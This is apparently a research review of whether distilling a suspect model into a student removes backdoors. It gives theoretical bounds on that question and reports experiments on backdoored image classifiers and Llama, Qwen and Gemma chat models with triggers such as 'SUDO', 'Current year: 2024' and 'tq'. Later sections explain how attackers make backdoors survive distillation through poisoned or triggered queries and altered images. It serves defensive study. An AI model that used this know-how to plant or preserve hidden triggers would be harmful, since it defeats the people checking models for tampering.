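| Original | accepts only $x^*$, a random password | a fresh random string | refuse |
| Backdoored | accepts only $x'$, a random password | $x^*$, an unrelated random string | refuse |

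The two rows have the same probability distribution, so the defender can only guess, even with unlimited computing power and a full view of the weights.

A student trained on 10,000 of the checker's answers has about a 1% chance of seeing the accepted password, so it almost always learns to refuse everything. The student and the backdoored checker both refuse the trigger, so the defender sees no conflict. But the original checker accepted that input, and the student, having learned only the usual answer, does not restore the unusual one that the attack removed. Relearning relies on the original answer at the trigger being the usual one, which is almost certain when the trigger is drawn at random after the original function is fixed.

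An attacker who chooses the trigger can also do well when the original function is honest. With one of the cut-off detectors for tax returns, the attacker raises the cut-off just far enough to let through one more return in a million, then files a return in that gap. A student trained on 10,000 answers can only place the cut-off somewhere between the two nearest returns in its sample, and that interval is typically more than a hundred times as wide as the attacker's gap. If every student puts its cut-off midway between those two returns, about half of them will let the attacker's return through. Adding students doesn't help, because their cut-offs are all imprecise in the same place. Their average error is still tiny, but the attacker has chosen a return where errors are common.

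The theorem bounds the student's error only on inputs drawn from $D$, and triggers such as a yellow square or the string "tq" may never occur in $D$. Also, when a hidden goal arises in ordinary training, nobody draws its trigger at random. Whether a student that has only seen ordinary signs will ignore a yellow square depends on how networks generalise, so we need experiments to find out.

### A class of limited capacity

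If a class contained every possible function, an attacker could change the answer on the trigger without changing any other answer. The student could then learn nothing about the trigger, however many other inputs it saw. A small VC dimension rules this out, because it forces the answers on different inputs to depend on one another.

For networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, the standard estimate comes from Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*. With $W$ weights in $L$ layers, the largest possible VC dimension lies between constant multiples of $WL\log(W/L)$ and $WL\log W$. Language models are usually transformers, which also let each position in a text draw on information from other positions through a step called attention. Yang, Srebro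 and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, give an upper bound of

$$d=O\big(LW\log(TW)\big),$$

where $T$ is the length of the input, and show that some transformers nearly reach it.

For a language model with 8 billion weights in 32 layers that reads 8,192 tokens, the base-2 logarithm is about 46. If the unspecified constant is 1, $d$ is about 12 trillion.

This figure is only a rough guide, because Yang and colleagues analyse hard attention, in which each position draws only on the positions with the highest score. Most real models use softmax attention, which spreads the weight over all positions. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a much looser upper bound for softmax attention. For a fixed architecture, that bound grows with the fourth power of the input length, while the paper's lower bound grows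 only in proportion to the length.

Both analyses also allow weights of unlimited precision. If a computer stores each weight in 16 bits, a network with $W$ weights has at most $2^{16W}$ different settings. Shattering $d$ inputs requires $2^d$ different functions, so $d$ can't exceed $16W$, which is 128 billion here, whichever kind of attention the model uses.

The next table shows what the theorem gives for these figures and for the raw parameter count. The explicit guarantee is better than a coin toss only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(30d)$.

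| Estimate of $d$ | $d\varepsilon$ at one in a million | Guarantee begins at $\varepsilon$ below | Queries per student at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (number of weights) | 8,000 | one in 240 billion | 48 billion |
| 128 billion (16-bit weights) | 128,000 | one in 3.8 trillion | 770 billion |
| 12 trillion (transformer formula) | 12 million | one in 350 trillion | 70 trillion |

With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the theorem gives no guarantee under any of these estimates. To get one, a defender would need tens of billions of queries per student, and the backdoor would have to be rarer than any test could confirm.

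This doesn't show that relearning fails. The VC dimension describes the hardest labelling problem a class can fit, which is nothing like reading traffic signs. Bartlett and colleagues prove their lower bound with a network that stores labels as the binary digits of its weights, then selects a weight and reads off the right digit. By their formula, a network of this kind with a billion weights in 48 layers can shatter about 150 billion inputs. But about 930 million of those weights only store labels, and each needs 162 binary digits of precision.

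The attack that matches the theorem is just as artificial, because it needs inputs that the class can shatter and an original function that labels them at random. The labels of real traffic signs depend on what the signs look like, which lets a network learn them from thousands of examples. A defender can measure a student's error without knowing $d$, but that error is an average, so it accounts for the trigger only if the trigger is a typical input.

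The theorem also assumes that the original function belongs to the class the student learns. A student much smaller than the suspect model may be unable to represent that function, and its error will then stop falling at some point, no matter how many queries the defender makes.

### Enough time to learn

The theorem's general learner has to list every labelling that the class can give to its sample. For a class with $d=1{,}000$ and a sample of 200,000 inputs, there can be more than $10^{2700}$ labellings. If the class has a fast learner, the defender can use that instead, but some classes have none.

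Theorem 5.5 of Christiano and colleagues concerns Boolean circuits, which compute with simple logic gates and which the Alignment Research Center regards as essentially as expressive as neural networks. A class of circuits has polynomial size if the number of gates grows only polynomially with $n$, the number of input bits. The theorem states that, under two cryptographic assumptions, this class is not efficiently defendable. The attacker needs to change the circuit's output on only one of the $2^n$ inputs to prevent every polynomial-time defender from beating a coin toss by a margin of $1/p(n)$, for any polynomial $p$.

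One assumption is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. These one-way functions make it possible to build pseudorandom functions, in which a secret key determines every answer but the answers look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. The attacker uses a pseudorandom function as the original. Even after seeing a million of its answers, a fast student can't predict the next one noticeably better than chance. If it could, it would be able to tell the function from real coin tosses, which the assumption rules out.

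Relearning means learning from samples labeled by the suspect model. If no efficient method can learn the original function from correctly labeled samples, then none can relearn it from a suspect model that gives the same labels, and the student can only guess the answer on the trigger.

The defender in the game can also read the circuit, so the attacker must hide the change there too. This requires the other assumption, that there is an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator, a program that rewrites a circuit to hide which of two circuits with identical behaviour it started from. The attacker also uses a punctured key, which gives the right answer on every input except the trigger and reveals nothing about the answer there.

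The proof uses an intermediate circuit that contains the punctured key and the correct answer for the trigger. This circuit behaves exactly like the original, so no efficient defender can tell the two apart after obfuscation. The backdoored circuit differs from the intermediate one only in its wrong answer for the trigger. Without the full key, the correct answer looks like a random bit, so the wrong answer looks equally plausible.

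Obfuscation by itself doesn't prevent relearning, because the student learns from the suspect model's answers and not its code. In the efficient version of the voting argument, the learner only has to succeed on answers that the original function would also have given, so only the original function must be learnable, however obscure the attacker makes the backdoored one. For example, if an ordinary fraud detector can be learned from its answers, an attacker can't protect a backdoor from relearning by scrambling the backdoored detector's weights.

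The defender would also notice if the original were unlearnable. A student trained to imitate a pseudorandom function would disagree with the suspect model on about half of all fresh inputs, so nobody would deploy it. Unlearnability is less of a concern for models produced by ordinary training, since at least one training run has already learned something close to the original from examples, though that run may have used more data and computing power than the defender has.

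Other defences can sometimes work even when a function can't be learned. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of functions whose answers look random, except on one input, whose answer is given separately in the function's description. No efficient student can learn these functions, but a defender who reads the description can check whether the suspicious input is the exception.

### Computation from an untrusted prover

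Theorem 5.5 applies to defenders who do their own computing. *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is about a defender who can get help from a far more powerful AI but doesn't trust it.

The AI supplies a model $f$ that should copy a trusted function $g$, such as a human expert's judgement. A wrong answer would be catastrophic on one randomly chosen input $x^*$. The defender can consult $g$ only before deployment. Inputs have $n$ bits, and $n^2$ bits are enough to describe any function in the class.

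1. The defender draws $n^3$ random inputs and records the answers of $g$. Let $B$ be the set of all functions in the class that match every one of these answers.
2. The AI states how many functions $B$ contains and proves it.
3. For each input that arrives after deployment, the AI must prove that more than 99% of the functions in $B$ agree with $f$. The defender flags the input if there is no valid proof.

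A function that differs from $g$ on at least a share $1/n$ of inputs has little chance of getting into $B$. It matches all the recorded answers with probability at most

$$\left(1-\tfrac1n\right)^{n^3}\approx e^{-n^2},$$

and the class contains only $2^{n^2}$ functions, so the probability that any such function gets in is at most about $(2/e)^{n^2}$, which is negligible. The functions in $B$ are therefore like a very large panel of accurate students. When $n$ is large enough, at least 99% of them agree with $g$ on $x^*$ with probability at least 99%. If $f$ gives a different answer there, at most 1% of the panel can agree with it, and the AI will not be able to prove otherwise.

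The defender could not count the panel without help, since that would mean checking $2^{n^2}$ functions. In an interactive proof, the defender instead asks the AI a series of randomly chosen questions that an honest prover can answer consistently and a dishonest one almost certainly cannot. A classic theorem guarantees such a proof, with fast checking, for anything a computer can calculate in polynomial memory. Counting the panel needs only that much memory, because a computer can go through the functions one at a time and keep a tally.

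This answers the problem of computation. A pseudorandom function doesn't defeat it, because the AI has unlimited computing power and can search all the keys.

The AI must give a proof for every input it receives in deployment. A service that handles a million requests a day would need a million proofs a day, each resting on a calculation over up to $2^{n^2}$ functions. The defender can send the random questions ahead of time, so that the AI only has to send one message, but that message must still contain the proof. The post lists the need for a proof on every input and the extreme difficulty of the computations as weaknesses. The proof's simple 99% bounds also require $n$ to be at least 10,000, which means a trillion answers from the trusted function.

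A defender who has only the suspect model can't consult $g$ but could record the answers of $f$ instead. The panel would be the same if none of the $n^3$ answers came from the backdoor, which requires a disagreement rate well below $1/n^3$. The trigger must still be random.

In PAC verification, an untrusted learner must prove to a checker that its model's overall accuracy is close to that of the best model in a class. Mutreja and Shafer (2026) prove in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that the number of random examples the checker needs grows at least as fast as the square root of the class's VC dimension. Such a check would do little against a backdoor, since a model that is wrong on one input in a million is still extremely accurate overall.

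### Rare behaviour that somebody wants

Relearning can also remove good behaviour that is missing from the student's training data. Suppose one tax return in a million looks fraudulent but is lawful because of an unusual exemption, and a clean fraud detector correctly passes it. If a student is trained on 31,600 of the detector's answers, there is a 97% chance that none of them involves such a return. In that case, the student will flag the exempt return as it would any similar-looking one.

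Voting makes the loss almost certain. In the earlier worked example, the 1,400 students would be trained on about 280 exempt returns in total, but most students would get none and would outvote the rest. The calculation does not depend on why a behaviour is rare, so the vote would discard what those 280 correct examples of the exemption taught.

Christiano and colleagues explain the theorem by saying that the attacker must choose a very "strange" function, while learning produces a more "normal" one. A lawful exemption is strange in the same sense, and the password checker is the extreme case. After relearning, it is useless because it refuses every password, even though it matches the original on all but one of about a million inputs.

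Losing the exemption hardly changes the student's overall accuracy. If a tax office handles 100 million returns a year and the loss affects about 100 of them, the student still agrees with the original model on 99.9999% of returns. But the error is systematic for the exempt filers, and it may recur every year.

Changing the number of queries only changes how rare a behaviour must be for the student to miss it. An exemption or a backdoor that affected one return in a thousand would appear about 32 times in 31,600 queries, and the student might well learn it. The defender can protect an exemption they know about by adding examples with labels they have checked themselves, but rarity alone can't distinguish a backdoor from an exemption they don't know about.

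### Assumptions about the task instead of the model

Goldwasser and colleagues don't require a random trigger, but they assume more about the task. The correct labels must lie close to a simple function that the attacker doesn't control. The attacker can then target any input and supply any model that is accurate on average.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
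| Who picks the input under attack? | Chance | The attacker |
| Who picks the input distribution and correct answers? | The attacker | Nature |
| Where must the simplicity lie? | In the class containing both functions | In the true labels |
| Does the defender have correct labels? | No | Some methods use them |
| What must the defender produce? | The original function's answer | An accurate answer that barely depends on the suspect model |

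Their definition of a secure cleaning method starts from a canonical distribution of clean models. The task determines this distribution, and the suspect model has no influence on it. It could be, for example, the range of models that honest training would produce. Write $\mathcal G$ for the distribution of the cleaned models and $\mathcal G^{\text{ideal}}$ for the canonical one. Whenever the suspect model's error is at most $\varepsilon_0$, the cleaned model must almost always have an error of at most $\varepsilon_1$. In the strictest version, it must also satisfy

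$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\mathcal G,\mathcal G^{\text{ideal}}\big)\le\mu(s).$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. As the defender increases the security parameter $s$, $\mu(s)$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. Whether the suspect model is backdoored or clean, the distribution of its cleaned version is within $\mu(s)$ of the same canonical distribution, so the two cases can differ by at most $2\mu(s)$ in TV.

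The defender can check the suspect model's accuracy with roughly $1/\varepsilon_0^2$ labelled examples, or about 10,000 for an error of 1%. It is harder to check that the true labels are simple, and in general the defender has to assume it. The guarantee does not apply if that assumption is false.

The method can protect an input that the attacker chose if, for example, the correct answer is nearly a linear function of $n$ features. The defender picks two other inputs on a straight line through the suspicious one, each uniformly random on its own. The suspect model is probably accurate on both, because it is accurate on most inputs. The defender extends the line through the model's two answers to estimate the answer for the suspicious input, repeats this with new pairs, and takes the median estimate.

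Extending the line to the suspicious input magnifies the suspect model's errors. Suppose the two other inputs are at distances 0.8 and 0.9 from the suspicious one, and their correct answers are 18 and 19. Extending the line gives 10. If the suspect model answers 18.1 and 18.9, the result is 11.7, so errors of 0.1 become an error of 1.7. With many features, random inputs tend to lie far from the suspicious one and at similar distances from it, and the error grows in proportion to the number of features, $n$. The basic theorem guarantees an answer within $\delta$ only if the suspect model is usually within $\delta/(20n)$. With 1,000 features, guaranteeing a cleaned tax estimate to within \$1,000 would require the suspect model to be usually accurate to within five cents.

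Goldwasser and colleagues also require cleaning to use significantly fewer resources than learning from scratch. The linear method meets this requirement because it needs no labelled examples and its number of queries doesn't grow with $n$, while learning a new linear function takes a number of examples at least proportional to $n$.

The suspect model helps even more when the correct answer depends on only about $\log n$ of the $n$ features, such as ten out of 1,024. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn such functions from random examples. A defender with a sufficiently accurate suspect model can learn them in polynomial time by querying the model on chosen inputs to find which combinations of features matter, then using correctly labelled data to estimate how much each one matters. The model's error must be at most a constant times $1/n^2$, which is on the order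 of one in a million for 1,024 features.

This definition does not help the filer with the unusual exemption, because a nearly linear cleaned model can flag the exempt return. The guarantee covers only the attacker's influence on that mistake. Relearning may also fail the requirement on computation, since training 1,400 students takes far more of it than training one new model. Relearning reduces the need for correct labels, so it makes most sense for a defender who has plenty of unlabelled inputs but cannot afford to label them.

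## Does a student taught on clean inputs stay clean?

A student taught on clean inputs usually stays clean, at least with the ordinary kinds of trigger that researchers have tested. They plant a backdoor in a model, distil the model on trigger-free queries that resemble its normal inputs, and then test the student on triggered inputs.

### Image classifiers

Using distillation this way goes back at least to 2020, when Yoshida and Fujino proposed it for image classifiers trained on tampered data in *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*. Their conference paper from the same year, *Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks*, also dealt with finding the tampered images.

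In *INK*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023) described distillation on trusted data as an effective defence against existing attacks and tested it on four of them. All four are hard to notice, because WaNet bends the image very slightly, LIRA adds a faint pattern, and SAA and NARCISSUS leave every poisoned training image with its correct label. The suspect models sorted small photographs into ten classes of objects and animals (CIFAR-10) or German traffic signs into 43 classes (GTSRB). Their backdoors worked on 79% to 99% of triggered images.

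Liu and colleagues distilled these models into students with the same design as the suspect model or a different one. In other runs, the query images came from another collection or covered a slightly different set of classes. The student's attack success rate never exceeded 3.5% in the 28 combinations they report.

Part of that 3.5% is ordinary error. A clean CIFAR-10 classifier with 86% accuracy, about what the suspect models had, would pick the attacker's class 1.6% of the time if it spread its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes. The CIFAR-10 students picked it 0.1% to 3.5% of the time, which is consistent with having no backdoor. On traffic signs, where accuracy was about 96%, the same calculation gives 0.1%, but the students ranged from 0.4% to 2.6%. The excess could be a small remnant of the backdoor, or the triggers may make the signs harder to read. A student taught by a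 clean model would help to tell these apart, but the comparison doesn't include one.

In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with a query set of 10,000 clean images, and their results are less clear-cut.

| Attack | Suspect model's attack success | Student's attack success | Student's clean accuracy |
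|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan, 8×8 patch | 99.6% | 17.8% | 72.6% |
| Trojan, watermark | 100% | 11.1% | 77.5% |
| BadNets, square | 97.8% | 9.1% | 76.2% |
| BadNets, grid | 99.9% | 4.3% | 74.6% |
| Blended pattern | 99.7% | 4.3% | 78.0% |
| Invisible change (L0) | 99.6% | 3.7% | 79.2% |
| Correctly labelled poison | 94.3% | 2.1% | 69.4% |
| Trojan, 3×3 patch | 98.7% | 1.7% | 72.9% |
| Invisible change (L2) | 100% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
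| Sig (spread over the image) | 97.3% | 0.0% | 77.4% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that distillation on clean images doesn't transfer backdoors, which seems fair for seven of the ten attacks. The students in those seven cases get about a quarter of clean images wrong, so a student with no backdoor would pick the attacker's class nearly 3% of the time. In all seven cases, the students pick it about that often or less.

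The top three rows are harder to explain as ordinary error. The 8×8 patch covers 64 of the image's 1,024 pixels, so it may confuse a weak classifier, and the 3×3 patch from the same family of attacks had almost no effect. Some triggers also push a model towards the attacker's class whether or not it has a backdoor, including many used in earlier attacks on distillation, according to *BackWeak* (2025). But the experiment has no student of a clean teacher to compare against here either, so a backdoor may have partly survived.

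*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that distillation "inevitably" erases artificial triggers missing from the clean data. *BackWeak* reports that a simply made backdoor with a faint trigger passes reliably to students. Still, in most of these image experiments, a backdoor that worked nearly every time in the suspect model almost disappeared in the student.

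### Six backdoored chat models

De Muri and colleagues ran the equivalent test on language models. They distilled the logits of each of six backdoored Llama 2 models into a clean Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. Their query set was Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 general instructions. The hidden behaviour in all six was answering harmful requests. To measure it, they gave each model 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and had another language model judge the replies.

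| Attack and trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Teacher, without | Student, with trigger | Student, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: "BadMagic" | 23.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| MTBA: any one of "BadMagic", "OpenAI", "2024" | 10.3% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| CTBA: those three together | 36.7% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Sleeper: "Current year: 2024" | 21.0% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| VPI: "Discussing OpenAI" | 19.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
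| RLHF-p: "SUDO" | 93.3% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

The columns with the trigger are attack success rates, and those without it are false trigger rates. The original Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to about 1% of untriggered requests.

Only the last row starts from a strong backdoor, planted by corrupting the human ratings used in the model's final stage of training. The backdoor worked on 280 of the 300 triggered requests. The student answered 6 of them, compared with 4 without the trigger. This is the best evidence in the table that distillation can remove a backdoor.

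The trigger had a much smaller effect on the other five teachers. It raised harmful answers by only 5.3 percentage points in the MTBA teacher, so even if the student had inherited half of that backdoor, the result would be hard to tell from noise. The largest gap in any student was in the VPI student, which gave 6 harmful replies without the trigger and 15 with it, a rise of 3 points. A gap like that would arise by chance about one time in fifteen, so finding one among six students isn't surprising. But the trigger added only 16 points in the VPI teacher, so the student could still have inherited about a fifth of that backdoor.

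De Muri and colleagues attribute the low rates to the rarity of the triggers. Attackers choose unusual words so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident, and those words appear in about 1% of Alpaca's instructions or not at all. The students therefore get no signal about the backdoor.

The choice of hidden behaviour probably also helped. One per cent of Alpaca is about 520 instructions, more than the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to install a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But Alpaca consists mostly of harmless requests, which backdoored and clean models both answer in the ordinary way, so even an instruction that happened to contain "2024" would rarely have shown the student a harmful request being answered.

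The students had also been through their own safety training. The RLHF-p teacher answered 12.7% of harmful requests without any trigger, and its student answered 1.3%. The student therefore picked up neither the backdoor nor its teacher's general tendency to answer harmful requests, which suggests that it largely kept the refusals it started with.

The student did learn other things from that teacher. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the original Llama 2 model scored 46%, while the RLHF-p teacher and the student both scored 38%. The student had evidently become much more like its teacher on ordinary questions while picking up almost none of the backdoor. The same set-up can transmit a backdoor, though. A trigger that De Muri and colleagues designed to survive distillation still worked on 25.3% of requests in a Llama 2 student.

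### A backdoor that nearly always works

Sumit and colleagues avoid both of these weaknesses. Their teachers give the fixed refusal to almost every prompt containing "tq", whatever the request, so harmless prompts can reveal the behaviour. In their main experiments, some queries contain the trigger. They also trained a set of students on 3,000 prompts without triggers, using both the teacher's answers and its logits. The rates below are averages over three runs, each with its own teacher.

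| Model family and sizes | Place of "tq" | Teacher refuses with "tq" | Student refuses with "tq" | Student refuses with other letter pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3B to 0.5B | random | 96.3% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Qwen, 3B to 0.5B | end | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama, 3B to 1B | random | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama, 3B to 1B | end | 100% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemma, 4B to 1B | random | 99.9% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
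| Gemma, 4B to 1B | end | 99.7% | about 0.1% | 0.1% |

Each student's refusal rate with "tq" was within 0.4 points of its rate with six other meaningless letter pairs. By this measure, the students had no specific response to the trigger.

The first row shows that a teacher can give bad answers even to clean queries. The Qwen students in that row also refused 1.5% of unaltered prompts. Their teachers refused 2.2% of such prompts, so about 66 of the 3,000 clean queries would have returned the fixed refusal. The students probably learned from these to refuse occasionally, but they did not learn to associate refusing with "tq", since nothing in the 66 prompts linked the two.

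This outcome is better than the theory guarantees. If a clean model would never have given that exact refusal, the disagreement rate $\varepsilon$ on ordinary prompts was about 2.2%. With 3,000 queries, $m\varepsilon$ is then about 66, far too high for the single-student bound to guarantee anything. In practice, the outcome depends partly on whether the odd answers have anything in common with the trigger. If the 66 refusals had all followed prompts with strange endings, the students might well have learned part of the backdoor.

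The experiment also uses only one trigger string and one harmless behaviour, and none of the students has more than a billion parameters. The largest test of ordinary triggers on clean queries seems to be the Llama 2 one, at 7 billion parameters. No one appears to have published a replication on a larger model, although one could easily have gone unnoticed in a paper on another subject.

### What relearning costs

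Accuracy losses in these experiments range from zero to about 20 points. The table compares each student with its teacher, using averages or ranges where there were several.

| Experiment | Queries | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Student's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 92.8% | 75.5% | under a third of the teacher's |
| Hong and colleagues, traffic signs | a fifth of the clean data | 88.1% | 89.8% | under a third of the teacher's |
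| Sumit and colleagues, MMLU | 3,000 | 55–64% | 37–46% | a sixth to a third of the teacher's |
| De Muri and colleagues, MMLU, without RLHF-p | 52,000 | 45–46% | 45–46% | same |

The students in Sumit and colleagues' rows were trained on data that included some triggered prompts. Those prompts probably made little difference, since their Gemma students scored the same with and without them.

Network size explains only a small part of the accuracy the CIFAR-10 students lost. The suspect model with the watermark backdoor scored 93.8%, while the student taught on clean images scored 77.5%. Hong and colleagues distilled the same suspect model into the same small network using a method that generates synthetic images. That student reached 89.1%, within 5 points of its teacher, but it also kept the backdoor, which worked 99% of the time. The other 11.6 points lost by the student taught on clean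 images must therefore come from the way it was taught, probably because 10,000 photographs are too few for this task.

On traffic signs, which look much more alike within each class than photographs of animals do, the student was slightly more accurate than its teacher and had an attack success rate of 0.3%. The accuracy lost in relearning an image classifier therefore seems to depend on how well the query set covers the task.

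A defender would also want to know how the student compares with a network of the same size trained directly on the 10,000 images with correct labels. If that network also reached about 75%, the suspect model would have saved the defender from labelling the images but added no accuracy. Liu and colleagues state that distillation beats training directly on the trusted data, but they report only attack success rates for distillation. So neither image experiment measures how much the suspect model contributed.

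The language models lose accuracy mostly because the student is smaller than the teacher. Sumit and colleagues distilled one of their 3-billion-parameter Llama teachers into a student of the same size, which scored 58.1% on MMLU. The teachers in that group averaged 57.7%. A 1-billion-parameter student trained by the same method scored 42.5%. This is a single run with 5% triggered prompts, but the 16-point gap between the two students is well outside the margin of error, which is about 3 points for a test of 798 questions.

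The experiments by Sumit and colleagues covered about twenty teachers and more than sixty students. They took only about 300 hours on single graphics cards, including the experiments that were discarded. The query sets were also far smaller than the theorem requires.

Relearning needed so few resources because the students were already trained. The student in the Llama 2 experiment scored 46% on MMLU before distillation and 45% or 46% afterwards, except with the RLHF-p teacher. Distillation did the student no harm but produced no gain that the test could detect. A defender who already has a clean chat model as good as the suspect has little reason to distil. Relearning would be worthwhile if the suspect model had a skill that the clean one lacked, but neither language experiment tests whether a student can learn such a skill without the backdoor.

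## What if the teaching inputs are poisoned or synthetic?

A student model usually doesn't pick up a backdoor when the distillation queries are clean and resemble the suspect model's normal inputs, but a defender can't always get such queries. Someone may have added prompts containing the trigger to a public dataset, or privacy rules may block access to the original data, so that the defender has to generate synthetic inputs. In either case, the suspect model may produce the hidden behaviour during distillation, and the student will learn it.

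### Triggered prompts among the queries

In their main experiment, Sumit and colleagues put "tq" into 150 of the 3,000 prompts. They assume an attacker who planted the backdoor in the suspect model and got some prompts into the query set, but doesn't control the answers. The suspect model generates those, and it gives the fixed refusal to nearly every prompt containing "tq".

The experiment used 18 backdoored teachers from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Half had learned the trigger, "tq", at a random place between words, and the other half at the end of the prompt. After distilling each teacher into a smaller model of the same family, the researchers gave teacher and student the same 120 new instructions. They tested each instruction with "tq" added, with each of six other letter pairs (such as "zx" and "qv") added, and with nothing added.

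Their main measure is selectivity. If a model refuses a share $A$ of prompts with the trigger and a share $C_j$ of prompts with the $j$th control pair, its selectivity is

$$S=A-\frac16\sum_{j=1}^{6}C_j .$$

A model that refuses every prompt with "tq" and none with the other letter pairs has a selectivity of 1, or 100 percentage points. Selectivity is zero when "tq" has no more effect than the other pairs. A model that never refuses and one that always refuses both have zero selectivity, so the table also gives refusal rates. Each figure is an average over three teachers or their students.

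| Family | Place of "tq" | Teacher refuses: "tq" / other pairs | Student refuses: "tq" / other pairs | Teacher's selectivity (points) | Student's selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | random | 96.3% / 51.4% | 16.1% / 18.6% | 45.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen | end | 99.5% / 99.0% | 95.0% / 43.7% | 0.5 | 51.3 |
| Llama | random | 99.5% / 38.3% | 47.4% / 28.4% | 61.2 | 19.0 |
| Llama | end | 100% / 70.6% | 96.9% / 5.8% | 29.4 | 91.0 |
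| Gemma | random | 99.9% / 14.1% | 79.2% / 25.5% | 85.8 | 53.7 |
| Gemma | end | 99.7% / 13.1% | 97.4% / 16.9% | 86.6 | 80.5 |

When the trigger was at the end of the prompt, every group of students refused at least 95% of triggered prompts. Students trained by the same teachers on clean queries had refused almost none. So including 5% triggered prompts in the query set was enough to stop distillation from removing the backdoor.

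Randomly placed triggers became less selective in all nine teacher–student pairs. The Qwen students mostly failed to learn the backdoor and refused about as often with other letter pairs as with "tq". The Gemma students learned it but refused more of the prompts with other letter pairs than their teachers had.

Triggers at the end became more selective in all six Qwen and Llama pairs. In Gemma, selectivity fell slightly in two pairs and rose in one. The Llama students kept the backdoor but almost stopped refusing on the wrong letters. An attacker would probably prefer the student's version, because users are less likely to set it off by accident.

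### Learning the backdoor without the teacher

To check whether these students inherited the backdoor from the suspect model, Sumit and colleagues trained more students on the same prompts without a teacher. The training data for these students paired the 2,850 clean prompts with human-written answers and the 150 triggered prompts with the fixed refusal. In two of the six conditions, they also trained students on the teacher's answers without its logits.

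| Family | Place of "tq" | Selectivity with answers and logits | With answers only | With no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | random | −2.6 | – | −1.2 |
| Qwen | end | 51.3 | 39.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama | random | 19.0 | 10.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama | end | 91.0 | – | 88.6 |
| Gemma | random | 53.7 | – | 9.8 |
| Gemma | end | 80.5 | – | 77.1 |

When the trigger was at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 examples alone. This helps explain why all three Llama students in the main experiment had a selectivity of about 91 points, although their teachers' selectivity ranged from 9 to 61. The examples had taught them which inputs should trigger the backdoor, and the teacher made little difference. When the trigger was placed randomly, the Llama and Gemma students needed the teacher to learn the backdoor.

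The Qwen students needed the teacher even when the trigger was at the end. Those trained on its answers alone refused 62% of triggered prompts, compared with 95% for full distillation and about 10% with no teacher. The answers-only and no-teacher sets contained the same 150 triggered examples, so the gap between them must come from the answers to clean prompts, which need not contain any trace of the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a related model's writing is easier for a student to imitate than human writing, which may leave the student more capacity to learn the few triggered examples.

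If an attacker can supply both prompts and answers, checking the suspect model won't keep the backdoor out of a Llama or Gemma student, because the student can learn it from the poisoned data instead of inheriting it from the model. Excluding triggered prompts from the query set prevented the backdoor in every model family, at least for this simple trigger.

The student's backdoor may not work at every position in the prompt where the teacher's did. Gemma teachers that had learned to refuse prompts ending in "tq" also refused 44% to 89% of prompts with "tq" in the middle. Their students refused 85% to 88% of prompts ending in "tq", but only 10% to 14% of prompts with it in the middle. Someone who tested "tq" only in the middle would wrongly conclude that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

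With the trigger at the end, 60 triggered prompts were too few to teach the Qwen students the backdoor, and 150 were enough. The attacker had used 200 poisoned examples on the teacher, so this threshold is in the range that Kaneko's argument suggested. The results with randomly placed triggers fit the argument less well. Even with 300 triggered prompts, the students refused 35% of prompts with "tq" and 34% with the other pairs, so they had learned only to refuse more often. But Kaneko assumes that someone repeats the attacker's training, whereas these students are a sixth of the teacher's size and were trained differently.

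These results cover only one trigger string and one harmless refusal, in models of at most 4 billion parameters. Sumit and colleagues also acknowledge that a 5% rate of triggered prompts is high for a public collection. But if the number of triggered prompts matters more than their share, 150 might be enough even in a much larger query set.

### Poisoned queries and a clean teacher

If the suspect model has no backdoor, it will answer a triggered prompt normally, so the prompt is harmless. But Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed with small classifiers, in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, that poisoned images can create a backdoor in the student even when the suspect model is clean.

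The poisoned images in the experiment carried a white patch, and the attacker had also altered them so that the clean teacher misclassified them. A person would still see a deer, but the teacher classified the picture as a frog. The student was therefore trained on many pictures in which the patch appeared with the label "frog". The researchers then tested the student on ordinary pictures of deer with the patch added. The clean teacher ignores the patch on these pictures, but with six of the eleven alteration methods, the student classified them as frogs at least 92% of the time. A student taught only on clean images did so 3% to 4% of the time.

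The other five methods did worse. Four had success rates between 24% and 83%, and the weakest had rates of 6% to 13%. Ma and colleagues think that with some of these methods the student learned to recognise the alteration instead of the patch, and the test images contained only the patch.

They also tried the ordinary attack, in which the attacker adds a patch and a false label but doesn't otherwise alter the picture. It worked nearly every time when the student learned from the labels, and almost never when the student learned only from the clean teacher's logits. Learning only from a clean teacher's outputs therefore protects the student against false labels, but not against the altered images, because the teacher misclassifies them.

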